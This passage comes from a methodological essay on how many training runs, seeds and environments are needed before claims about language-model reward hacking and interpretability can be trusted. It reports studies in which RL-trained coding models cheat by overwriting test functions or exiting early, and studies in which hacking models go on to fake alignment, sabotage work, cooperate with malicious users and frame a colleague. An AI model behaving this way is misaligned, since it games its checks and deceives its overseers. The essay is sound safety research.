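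Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that rounding is only part of the explanation. They think the starting model's structure steers updates towards certain regions of its weight matrices, and rounding then hides the smaller changes elsewhere. They also criticise the earlier study's fixed tolerance, because the gap between neighbouring BF16 values depends on the size of the weight. Using a measure that accounts for this, they compared five public models that different teams had trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either model of a pair changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

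To test their explanation, Zhu and colleagues rotated weight matrices without changing the model's outputs, and the extra overlap disappeared. They conclude that the pattern comes from the starting model's geometry. But rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights, so the result fits the rounding explanation too. Under either explanation, the overlap comes largely from the starting model, and it is little evidence of whether a mechanism would appear again with another seed.

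### Features, and the seeds of the analysis tools

Researchers can also compare runs by the features that training strengthens. They usually find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as sarcasm or legal language.

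One informal check used this method on emergent misalignment, with three seeds each for a Llama and a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researchers ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had changed them and kept the top 200 for each seed. All three seeds shared 145 of these features in Llama and 158 in Qwen. The cut-off explains some of the mismatches, since 93% to 100% of one seed's top 100 appeared in another seed's top 200.

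The lists as a whole were more stable across seeds than some of the features of most interest, the ten in each model that the researchers had earlier linked to misalignment. In Llama, all ten were in the top 200 for every seed. In Qwen, only five were, although nine were there for at least two seeds. A claim about one particular Qwen feature might therefore not have held up under a different seed, even though fine-tuning changed much the same set of features across seeds in both models.

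This was supervised training, in which every seed learns from the same texts, so the lists from reinforcement learning runs could differ more.

Comparing features across training runs requires using the same autoencoder for every run, because the features an autoencoder learns depend on its own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If a researcher trains a separate autoencoder for each of two runs and finds 30% of the features in common, the runs may not differ at all.

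An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reached the more reassuring conclusion that its autoencoder training was robust across two seeds. But autoencoders trained with different seeds can reconstruct the activations equally well while learning different features, so similar overall training results don't show that the features match.

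The features that fail to reappear seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters. A feature that fires on an unusual function name could easily be unstable, so anyone who finds a "cheating feature" should check that it reappears with another autoencoder seed.

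Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can reflect a reproducible subspace, a small group of dimensions that each autoencoder divides up differently. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) found a similar pattern with another tool that describes a model's activations using a set of learned directions. Across seven model families, with five seeds each, subspaces from different seeds had a similarity of 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. But only 24% to 47% of the individual directions matched one from another seed with a cosine above 0.9. All the runs for a given model started from the same initial directions, which probably helped them agree.

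Simpler tools largely avoid the problem. A difference between two averages involves no random starting values, and a standard linear probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution. Their results still depend on which answers the researcher happened to sample and how they split the data into training and test sets. As with circuits, it is therefore worth repeating the analysis on a single run first.

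### Which quantities have been stable

The most repeatable finding is that a behaviour appears when the reward strongly favours it and the policy has many chances to discover it. Every untreated LeetCode run learned to overwrite the tests, as did all of Wu and Tang's runs in a similar environment. Average benchmark scores have also been fairly stable across GRPO runs from a shared checkpoint, usually differing by no more than about a point.

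Results have varied much more across seeds when they depended on a few events early in training, as with the imperfect monitors. Scores on narrow skills, format compliance and answer length have also varied, sometimes while the average score barely changed. Inside the model, subspaces and groups of features have been more repeatable than single features or weights, but most of that evidence comes from supervised training or from retraining the analysis tool.

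For the coding model, a researcher could reasonably predict that a run with a new seed would learn to overwrite the tests within about 100 steps. They would have much less basis for predicting which exploit it would favour, or whether ablating the first run's cheating direction would stop the new run from cheating.

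## What one, two or three runs can show

A researcher who puts a thousand prompts to the trained coding model learns a lot about that model but still has only one sample of the training process. Treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent samples is called pseudoreplication. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) give the example of testing whether male mice have heavier brains than females by weighing either one brain of each sex five times or five brains of each sex once. Both plans give ten numbers, but the first compares only two mice. In 200 animal studies that treated parents and measured their offspring, Lazic and colleagues found this mistake in 46% and valid replication in only 22%. They add that no later analysis can fix the mistake, because the study still has too few animals.

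*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. When the treatment is a training recipe, that unit is the run, and the prompts are only used to measure it. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) advises reducing each run to one number, such as its cheating rate, and computing errors from those numbers, and suggests using at least ten seeds.

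Prompts are the right unit of analysis if the claim is only about the model being studied. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that studies with very few models describe only those models and generalise over test items instead. The items may still not be independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which turns 670 rows into 52 units in one measurement. The resulting error estimates are valid for new prompts, but not for new runs.

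### Why more prompts barely help

Suppose a researcher trains R runs, tests each on P prompts and averages all the scores. If each run gets its own random prompts, the variance of that average is

σ_run² / R + σ_prompt² / (RP),

where σ_run is the standard deviation (SD) of the runs' true averages, and σ_prompt is the SD of scores between prompts within a run.

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between runs and 40 points between prompts, a researcher who tests one run on 1,000 prompts and ignores the variation between runs would report a standard error of 40/√1,000, or 1.3 points. The true standard error is √(100 + 1.6), or 10.1 points, for one run and 5.8 points for three. Using 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000 reduces the error for one run only from 10.08 to 10.01.

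In practice, all the runs usually use the same prompts. Some prompts are harder for every run, and the prompt variance this causes doesn't shrink as R grows. This makes little difference here, because the whole prompt term is at most 1.6, while the run term is 33 even with three runs.

Survey statisticians express the same loss as a design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1). *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies this formula to model evaluation. Here n is the number of prompts per run, and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between runs. In the example, ρ is 100/1,700, so the design effect is about 60. The thousand prompts therefore give as much information about the recipe as 17 prompts would if each went to a separately trained model.

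The run SD in the formula has to come from independent runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, warns against substituting the spread between prompts or the step-to-step variation in a score. The runs also need to differ in everything that would differ in a real repetition. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) used a mixture of GRPO and imitation to correct the mistakes of a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites. On their hardest task, clicking a "Remote" filter on a job site, success rates had an SD of 0.18 when the runs trained on subsets of one batch of data, and 0.36 when each run got a fresh batch. Three of the ten runs on fresh batches failed almost completely, compared with none of the 24 runs on subsets.

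Even researchers who know about pseudoreplication can commit it. Five runs on the filter task had success rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. Sahu and Pandey pooled the results from 21 test screens per run and resampled all 105, which gave a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.63. A standard interval computed from the five run averages runs from about 0.05 to just over 1, covering nearly every possible rate. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) avoided this problem by resampling whole runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a study of how policies exploit language-model judges.

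### Intervals, bounds and p-values for a few runs

The usual 95% interval for a mean over R runs is

mean ± t × s / √R,

where s is the SD of the run averages and t comes from Student's distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. With few runs t is large, because s is itself a poor estimate. The table gives the resulting width, along with two other limits on what a small number of runs can show.

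| Runs | 95% interval, in sample SDs either side | Lower bound on how often the recipe gives an effect seen in every run | Smallest two-sided permutation p-value, with this many runs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 22% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 37% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 47% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 74% | 0.00001 |

The three Greek-reasoning runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, which gives a 95% interval for the mean of 73.8 ± 10.9 points. The SD is also uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

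Three runs can also agree by luck and make the interval much too narrow. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three happened to agree and the next 17 did not.

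The lower bound applies to effects that are either present or absent in a run. If a recipe produces the effect in a fraction p of its runs, R runs will all show it with probability p^R. The bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Three successes out of three are therefore compatible with a recipe that works only 37% of the time. Raising the bound to 95% takes 59 successes in a row, which would cost about $2,400 at roughly $40 per plain LeetCode run. By the same calculation, if none of three runs cheats, the recipe could still produce cheating in up to 63% of runs.

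A permutation test measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would give a difference at least as large as the one observed. Six runs can form two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every treated run scores higher than every untreated one, two of those 20 are as extreme (the actual grouping and its mirror image), so the p-value is 0.10. With four runs per group, it can fall to 2/70, or 0.029. Correcting standard errors for clustering doesn't solve the shortage of runs. According to *GYROval*, tests that use this correction give false positives 8% to 12% of the time at a nominal 5% level, even with 11 to 20 clusters.

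### What the LeetCode significance test covers

*Steering RL Training* reports whether each treatment differs significantly, at the 1% level, from a baseline trained without the loophole. For each of the 113 test problems, the researchers averaged 30 scores, ten from each of three seeds. They then compared treatment and baseline with a paired t-test over the problems.

Pairing by problem removes differences in difficulty, but the test estimates its error from how much the gap between treatment and baseline varies across problems. Suppose the three treated runs happened to score two points better than the recipe usually does, on easy and hard problems alike. The average gap would grow by two points and its spread would stay the same, so the test would count this luck as part of the treatment effect. A significant result means that these three treated models would probably also beat the three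 baseline models on new problems of the same kind, but three new treated runs might not.

Suppose, as an invented example, that accuracy varies between runs with an SD of 3 points, the gap varies across 113 problems with an SD of 15 points, and the treatment does nothing. The test has a standard error of 15/√113, or 1.4 points, so any gap above 3.7 points counts as significant at the 1% level. But seed variation alone gives the gap between two three-run averages an SD of 2.4 points, or 2.8 once the variation between problems is added. About 19% of ineffective treatments would therefore pass the test, instead of the intended 1%.

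The study's most surprising result, that models trained with a perfect monitor solved more problems than the baseline, depends on this test, which gave p below 0.01 for both penalties and screening. With three runs on each side, a permutation test over runs could not give a p-value below 0.10 for either comparison. Both comparisons also use the same baseline runs, so if those runs scored slightly low by chance, both treatments would look good.

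A test across problems can show that the three models trained with the 90% monitor and a penalty, taken together, cheat more than the baseline. But only one of the three runs hacked, which is compatible with a training recipe that produces hacking in anywhere from 1% to 91% of runs.

Elsewhere the study treats runs as data points. Across all the monitored runs, after adjusting for the monitor's accuracy, coding performance was 2.3 points higher with screening than with penalties. The 95% interval, from 0.3 to 4.3, reflects variation between runs. The researchers gave no p-values when they compared how monitors fared in hacked and unhacked runs, because they had too few runs.

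A paper with only one run per condition can still be clear about what its intervals cover. *Decoupling Perception from Description* computes its intervals from paired differences between requests and warns that they "do not describe variation across training runs."

### What one run establishes

One run is enough to show that something can happen. If a single LeetCode run produces a model that overwrites the tests in most of its 1,130 evaluation answers, then reinforcement learning on coding problems can teach a model to cheat without any instruction to do so. The evidence about that model has to be solid, and testing it on many prompts can provide this. If the researcher picked the best of many layers or directions, for instance, the result should be checked on new answers from the same model.

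On one task, He and colleagues found that no pair of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads was enough to carry the answer over, while exactly one pair was enough in each of the five models they compared it with. All the models were at least 98.9% accurate, so equally accurate models don't always need equally many heads. Comparing a few models can show that such differences occur, but not how often.

A single run is much weaker evidence that something can't happen than that it can. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey reported that their model never clicked the "Remote" filter in 14 test cases and concluded that training could not teach it to. They withdrew the claim after the five-seed replication, in which the success rate reached 0.86. They calculate that showing that training has some effect takes at most five runs per condition, but distinguishing two variable effects that differ by 0.18 takes about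 46.

### When a large effect needs only a few runs

Researchers often justify a small number of runs by the size of the effect, which can be a good argument if the effect is large compared with the spread between runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* compared GRPO with VEPO, a modified version of it, using the same three seeds for both. VEPO gained 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with the smaller model (95% interval 1.8 to 2.6) and 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 with the larger one. Three runs were enough to detect a two-point gain because the SD between seeds was about half a point. *What Broke & Why* measured an SD of about 5 points. With that much spread, detecting a two-point gain would take about 99 runs per condition, and detecting a five-point gain would take about 16.

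The estimate of the spread should also use more than the few runs in question, as the robot tasks show. Earlier runs of the same recipe are the best source. A standard deviation taken from another recipe could be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make the estimated number of runs needed wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The argument fails when runs fall into two groups, because the scores of successful runs don't show how often other runs fail. Sahu and Pandey found that runs on the filter task clustered around success rates of 0.09 and 0.80, and they estimated the chance of a failed run at about 30%. At that rate, three runs would all succeed about a third of the time, and it would take nine to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

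The argument works for the untreated runs in the LeetCode study. They cheated in 79% of answers, while the baseline cheated in almost none. Even if cheating rates had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, that gap would be nearly ten standard errors. With three seeds, it is harder to rule out that some untreated runs never find the loophole, but other evidence makes this unlikely. The researchers tried four variations on the prompt or the loophole, once each, and the model learned to hack every time. Hacking also emerged in all ten of Wu and Tang's runs in a similar environment.

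The argument is weaker for the probe with a penalty. None of its three runs hacked, but a fourth plausibly could, as some runs with other monitors did.

### What to add when more seeds are too expensive

The most useful addition is one more seed that the researcher does not examine until they have written down the prediction. While studying the first run, the researcher has probably tried several layers, thresholds and definitions and kept what worked, so its result probably looks stronger than it should. Only the second run is a clean test, so the lower bound is the 5% for one run. The 22% for two runs would apply only if the researcher had fixed the claim before seeing either.

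A specific prediction partly makes up for having few runs, because it is less likely to come true by luck. Lyu and colleagues predicted which type of worthless answer a policy would first learn to use against a judge. For each type, such as a lone opening brace, they multiplied how often the starting model wrote it by how often the judge accepted it. They then planted two types of answer in each of several starting models and trained six runs. They predicted the right type in all six, which guessing between the two would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing. Hacking also began within the predicted range of steps each time. They predicted the first exploit correctly in three of four other runs, where they blocked one type of answer.

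The next best addition is to test the first run's direction by ablating it in another run. Many studies already have a suitable run because they trained extra seeds to compare behaviour, so they would only need to generate and score answers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) warns that, for unstable autoencoder features, a description worked out in one run may not apply in another.

Trott suggests that researchers who can't train their own seeds use openly released model families such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Released models are most useful for claims about pretraining, since developers rarely release several reinforcement learning runs of one recipe. They tend to differ in data and settings as well as seed, so a finding that holds across them is broader than one that holds across seeds. If a finding doesn't hold across them, the failure could have many causes. Trott adds that the available models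 are not a representative sample of possible ones, because developers build them for particular research or commercial purposes.

Smaller replicas rank below these because they are different models, but they can be trained many times. Lyu and colleagues trained 46 runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on a single graphics card, and the whole project took about 242 GPU hours. With that many runs, a researcher can see whether outcomes split into groups. But the amount of variation may not carry over to the full-size model. Sahu and Pandey's 35-billion-parameter model sometimes failed completely to learn the filter click. A 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture succeeded in 71% to 100% of cases at all four adapter sizes they tried, so testing only that model would have suggested that the training was reliable.

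Extra checkpoints from the same run don't count as extra runs, because they share its seed and most of its history. They can show when a direction appeared in that run, but if the policy found the loophole at step 90, every later checkpoint comes from a policy that had already found it. Restarting from step 100 with new seeds has a similar limitation, because it varies only the randomness after that step. Lyu and colleagues left the four runs with a blocked answer out of their pooled tests, because each repeated an earlier run from the same checkpoint with the same seed. They also checked their main result by counting starting checkpoints instead of runs, which reduced 18 successful predictions to nine.

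## How the environment and the training recipe shape the finding

Suppose the researcher trains the coding model with ten seeds and finds a working cheating direction every time. By the bound for ten successes out of ten, the recipe very probably produces such a direction in at least 74% of runs. But all ten runs started from Qwen3-4B, and all ten models cheated by replacing run_tests(), so the runs give no information about models that start from other weights or cheat in another way.

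The variance formula for runs and prompts has a counterpart for environments. If a researcher trains R runs in each of E environments, the variance of the overall average is

σ_env² / E + σ_run² / (ER),

where σ_env is the standard deviation of the environments' true averages. Suppose results vary with an SD of 10 points between environments and 5 points between runs. As an estimate for environments in general, ten runs in one environment have a standard error of 10.1 points, while two runs in each of five environments have one of 4.7. Researchers don't draw environments at random, so the formula is only a guide, but no number of seeds can shrink its first term. The same reasoning applies to starting models and training methods.

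### One behaviour, seven training methods

Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models trained to show a chosen behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results of such tests depend on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Starting from two models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, they trained in three harmless behaviours: eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military.

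Six of the seven methods add the behaviour to a finished model. They train it to imitate example conversations, train it to imitate invented documents such as news articles, or use DPO. Each is done either with the special data alone or with an equal amount of unrelated text added. The seventh method, integrated training, repeats the model's original DPO stage with less than 2.5% of the examples altered or added. This method is the closest to how a behaviour might arise by accident. With repeats and variants, the suite contains 61 models.

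A stronger behaviour might be easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried four tools, each of which worked from the difference between the trained model's activations and those of a reference model:

- An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words.
- Steering with the difference, after which another language model guesses the behaviour from the resulting texts.
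- The logit lens, which converts the difference into the tokens it would make more probable.
- The Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers.

The training methods differed widely in how readable they made a behaviour, and their ranking seldom held for another behaviour, tool or base model. In the OLMo model that learned the submarine habit from conversations alone, the logit lens gave related tokens 69% of the probability at the last layer, compared with 3% for integrated training. One layer earlier, conversations alone scored 0.3%, the lowest of the five methods. For the Italian food preference, DPO with unrelated text scored 1% at the last layer and conversations alone 0.02%, the reverse of their order in the submarine models, though scores this low may be mostly noise.

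Integrated training had the most consistent effect, giving the lowest or second-lowest score with oracles and steering for nearly every behaviour on both base models. Adding unrelated text had no consistent effect, although an earlier study had found that it reliably made behaviours harder to read. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, the added text clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Models trained on newly generated texts for the submarine habit were harder to read with the logit lens and steering, even though the behaviour and its strength stayed the same.

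Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 students, each of which learned a behaviour by imitating the answers of a teacher built on the other base model. Oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. The rate was lowest for students of DPO teachers, at 5.6%. They suggest that specially written training data has an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the model, whereas a student is trained only on the teacher's ordinary writing with the behaviour mixed in. If they are right, the tools succeeded on directly trained models partly by detecting the style of the training data.

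The researchers trained each OLMo cake model with three different orders of the training data, and in most cases the three scores were close. This is some evidence that the differences between methods are more than seed noise. But the cake beliefs were hard to read with most methods, and scores near zero have little room to vary. The submarine habit would have been a better test, but the researchers lacked the resources to repeat it.

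Matching the strength of the behaviour across the seven methods also required different learning rates and very different amounts of data. For the Italian food preference in OLMo, integrated training used 378,301 examples, while DPO on the finished model with unrelated text used 256. Some of the gap between methods may come from the amount of training.

All of this training was supervised or preference-based. The study includes no reinforcement learning with checked rewards, which Szablewski and colleagues expect could leave different traces. If their explanation for the students also applies here, a policy that learns from its own answers might be hard to read too, because those answers are in its usual style, but this is still a conjecture.

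### When reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

Studies of reward hacking disagree even about whether the behaviour to be explained occurs. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack the company's own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, pretending to be aligned, sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. The models had information about the hacks beforehand, either from the prompt or from synthetic documents, which are invented texts that describe the hacks in the style of ordinary web pages.

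Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models and programming-contest problems in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their environment allowed the same three hacks: an object that counts as equal to anything, a command that exits with a success code before the tests run, and a file that changes the test report to "passed". Most of the models learned to hack, but they misbehaved much less consistently than Anthropic's models did.

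In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on a varied set of software tasks and left them to discover the hacks themselves. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, learned to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also cheated more often in some new environments, but they showed almost no other misbehaviour.

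Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) did find wider misalignment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose test cases were deliberately wrong, with hints about the hacks in the prompt. Misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to hack.

| Study | Starting models | Tasks | Source of information about the hacks | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Company coding environments | Prompt or documents | Strong on all tests |
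| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Contest problems with three hacks | Prompt, documents or both | Some, mostly on two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Varied software tasks with many hacks | None | Almost none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | 103 problems with wrong tests | Prompt, with or without documents | Clear in hacking runs |

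The two studies that used GPT-OSS 120B disagree less than their headline results suggest. Golechha and colleagues found only a minimal increase in the model's misalignment when the prompt included hints. With documents alone, the model never learned to hack, and with both hints and documents, its misalignment score fell. Most of their positive results came from the Olmo models, which Yudelson and Ivanov didn't train. The choice of model could therefore account for much of the difference. But Yudelson and Ivanov's two models are not immune to broad misalignment, since they also showed that supervised training can cause it in both.

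Information about the hacks is another possible explanation. Synthetic documents can't be essential, because hints in the prompt were enough to produce some misalignment in the other three studies. But all three told the model about the hacks through either documents or prompts, while Yudelson and Ivanov did neither. Perhaps describing the hacks teaches the model to see them as one kind of bad behaviour, which it then associates with a bad character. None of the three later studies tested this by training the same model in the same environment with and without any mention of the hacks.

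Golechha and colleagues' prompt also told the model not to use the hacks, so hacking meant disobeying an instruction. Yudelson and Ivanov ran a similar test by adding a severe warning against cheating partway through training. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and the misalignment scores hardly changed. However, their model had learned to hack before it saw the warning, so this is a weaker test than including the warning from the start.

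Researchers have made opposite predictions about how the variety of hacks affects misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise three hacks without learning anything general, so more variety might produce more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used more variety and found less misalignment. They consider whether varied hacks teach the model a set of techniques, while a few memorised hacks encourage it to adopt a single identity as a cheat, but they admit that this explanation is somewhat after the fact. Neither team varied the number of hacks while keeping the model and the prompt fixed.

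Golechha and colleagues varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They saw more misalignment without it in some comparisons, and suspect that the penalty encourages the model to hack without mentioning the hack in its reasoning. But they used few seeds, and Olmo 7B scored 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty, so the penalty can't explain why they found so little misalignment.

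The studies also report conflicting results on inoculation prompting as a remedy, which here means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny found that it reduced misalignment to about the level of models that never hacked, while Golechha and colleagues saw their highest misalignment rates on two tests with such prompts. Jose and Stastny trained five runs per condition, but Golechha and colleagues trained only one per prompt, so the seed could explain their result. The model or the drift penalty could also explain it.

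The seed also affects the size of the effect. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague to expand its own role. Two Olmo 7B runs that learned about the hacks from documents framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. Absolute rates are even harder to compare across studies, because the tests and judges differ. Golechha and colleagues replaced the original judges, which had counted gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned, and dropped two of the six tests.

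Jose and Stastny show most clearly how earlier training can change the effect of the same environment. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some models on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models spoke well of hacking and defended the view when challenged. But after learning to hack, they scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had not seen the documents. The two ranges do not overlap, which gives the smallest permutation p-value possible with four runs in one group and five in the other, 0.008. The documents alone had already raised misalignment somewhat, mainly on one test, but the difference between the groups remained without that test.

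Researchers who look only at published successes may also overestimate how often reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour. According to a commenter on the post by Yudelson and Ivanov, several private attempts to produce misalignment through reward hacking failed and were never published, though this account is second-hand.

### The same pattern in supervised training

Emergent misalignment from supervised training also depends on the recipe. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Two models, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were more misaligned than their copies with both seeds, and three others were with only one seed. Both DeepSeek-V3.1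 and Qwen3-235B have more than 200 billion parameters.

When the researchers trained the models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. Some of this increase is probably due to the test, whose questions about harm and safety overlap with bad medical advice. Someone would have concluded that almost any model is susceptible after studying only the medical data, but that most are not after studying only the code.

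The length of training also mattered. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 but showed no misalignment yet. Two researchers using the same model, data and seed could therefore disagree about whether the training causes misalignment if one stopped earlier.

### Same answers and rewards, different starting checkpoints

The starting model can affect a reinforcement learning run through the answers it writes and through how it learns from them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated these two effects by rewarding answers to arithmetic problems at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct.

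The researchers used two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which uses more selective data. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on both sets. Within each set, the two checkpoints received the same answers and rewards, and their adapters started from the same values. The researchers ran each combination of checkpoint and answer set 16 times.

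| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that learned | Accuracy before | Mean change, in points | Accuracy of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint improved more with either set of answers. But its mean gain of 4.5 points on the earlier checkpoint's answers comes almost entirely from one run, which gained 66.5 points. The other 15 runs averaged a gain of about 0.4 points. The gain of 13.7 points on its own answers is better evidence, since no single run could account for more than about a fifth of it.

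Checkpoints from the same stage of pretraining also responded differently. When each checkpoint wrote its own answers during training, the mean change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 across 12 checkpoints, and only three gained more than 10 points. At the checkpoint with the largest gain, four of the eight runs reached at least 59% accuracy and the other four did much worse, so some of the variation between checkpoints may come from the seeds.

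Equal accuracy before RL doesn't mean that two starting models are interchangeable. Two OLMo checkpoints both solved 3.5% of the problems, but after RL that rewarded correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

Random rewards are also a useful control for mechanistic studies. If a direction grows stronger when the reward favours cheating, researchers can train the same starting model on the same problems with random rewards. If the direction strengthens just as much, the content of the reward is not the cause.

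### One starting policy, different hacking dates

The recipe also matters when the starting model stays the same. Deng and colleagues found that the timing of hacking depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. Putting easy problems first brought hacking on earlier than many alternatives did. They suggest this is because the hard problems are left for later, when few honest solutions compete with the hack.

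They then used their simulator to choose four problem orders that should delay hacking, and tested them in real training. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than under four ordinary orders. For comparison, estimating the median onset in five runs from five other runs of the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5%. The order therefore had a large effect compared with the variation between seeds.

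This affects which checkpoints researchers should compare. At step 100, a policy trained in one order may hack the reward in most of its answers while a policy trained in another order still rarely does. A difference between their activations at that step could reflect how often each model hacks rather than how it represents hacking. Comparing checkpoints with similar hacking rates reduces this problem, although those checkpoints will have had different amounts of training.

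### Choosing a second environment

The researcher should first write down the claim and list what all the existing runs share: the starting model, problems, exploit, prompt, reward and training settings. For each item, the researcher asks whether it alone could have produced the result. The researcher should change the most likely item first, because if the result doesn't hold after that change, there is no need to test the others.

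| Claim | Change first | New training run |
|---|---|---|
| This direction detects cheating | The exploit | Same model and problems, but a different loophole |
| Rewarding cheating strengthened this direction | The reward | Same model and problems, with random rewards |
| Learning to hack causes wider misalignment | Information about the hacks | Same model and tasks, with no mention of the hacks |
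| Models that learn this hack acquire this direction | The starting model | Same environment, with a model from another family |

The cheating direction may track the specific exploit rather than cheating in general, because nearly every cheating answer contains an extra run_tests() function. Deng and colleagues' second environment is well suited to testing this, since it uses the same pool of LeetCode problems and the same reward values, but its exploit is to memorise example cases in the prompt. To rule out an effect of the examples themselves, the researcher can add them to the original prompt and check that the direction still works there.

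A medical chat environment that rewards flattery would be a poor choice for the second environment. It differs from the first in its problems, prompts, reward and exploit, so if the direction failed to detect flattery, we couldn't tell which difference caused the failure. A success would be impressive, but this test is better saved for a claim that has already held under smaller changes.

Before testing the direction in a new environment, the researcher needs to check that the environment produces the behaviour. When Golechha and colleagues relied on documents alone, neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack, so those runs could not have shown whether a hacking direction carries over. One pilot run is usually enough for this check. The researcher should then fix the pass and fail criteria before looking at the activations, as with a new seed.

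A clear pass in one new run shows that the direction can work with another exploit. A single failure could be due to the seed, so more runs are needed to interpret it. Three plain LeetCode runs cost about $120, and the researcher can compare their results with the spread among runs in the original environment. If all three fail while the original runs keep passing, the researcher should limit the claim to the original exploit.

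Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only when two factors change together. Testing every combination of three factors with two settings each would take eight recipes. With three seeds per recipe, that is 24 runs, which would cost roughly $960. Most researchers will do better to test only the one or two combinations where they have reason to suspect an interaction.

Even if the researcher had drawn the two environments at random, success in both would be compatible with a direction that works in only 22% of environments. To support a claim about reward hacking in general, researchers therefore need to test more environments before they add more seeds.

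## Telling a difference in wording or format from a difference inside the model

If cheating and the extra run_tests() function appear together in every comparison, adding seeds and environments can't show whether the coding model's cheating direction tracks cheating or only the function. A simple model of activations shows how much of the surface cue ends up in the direction, and when none of it does.

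### How a cue gets into a direction

Suppose a language model's activations on an answer are

x = a·u + b·v + noise.

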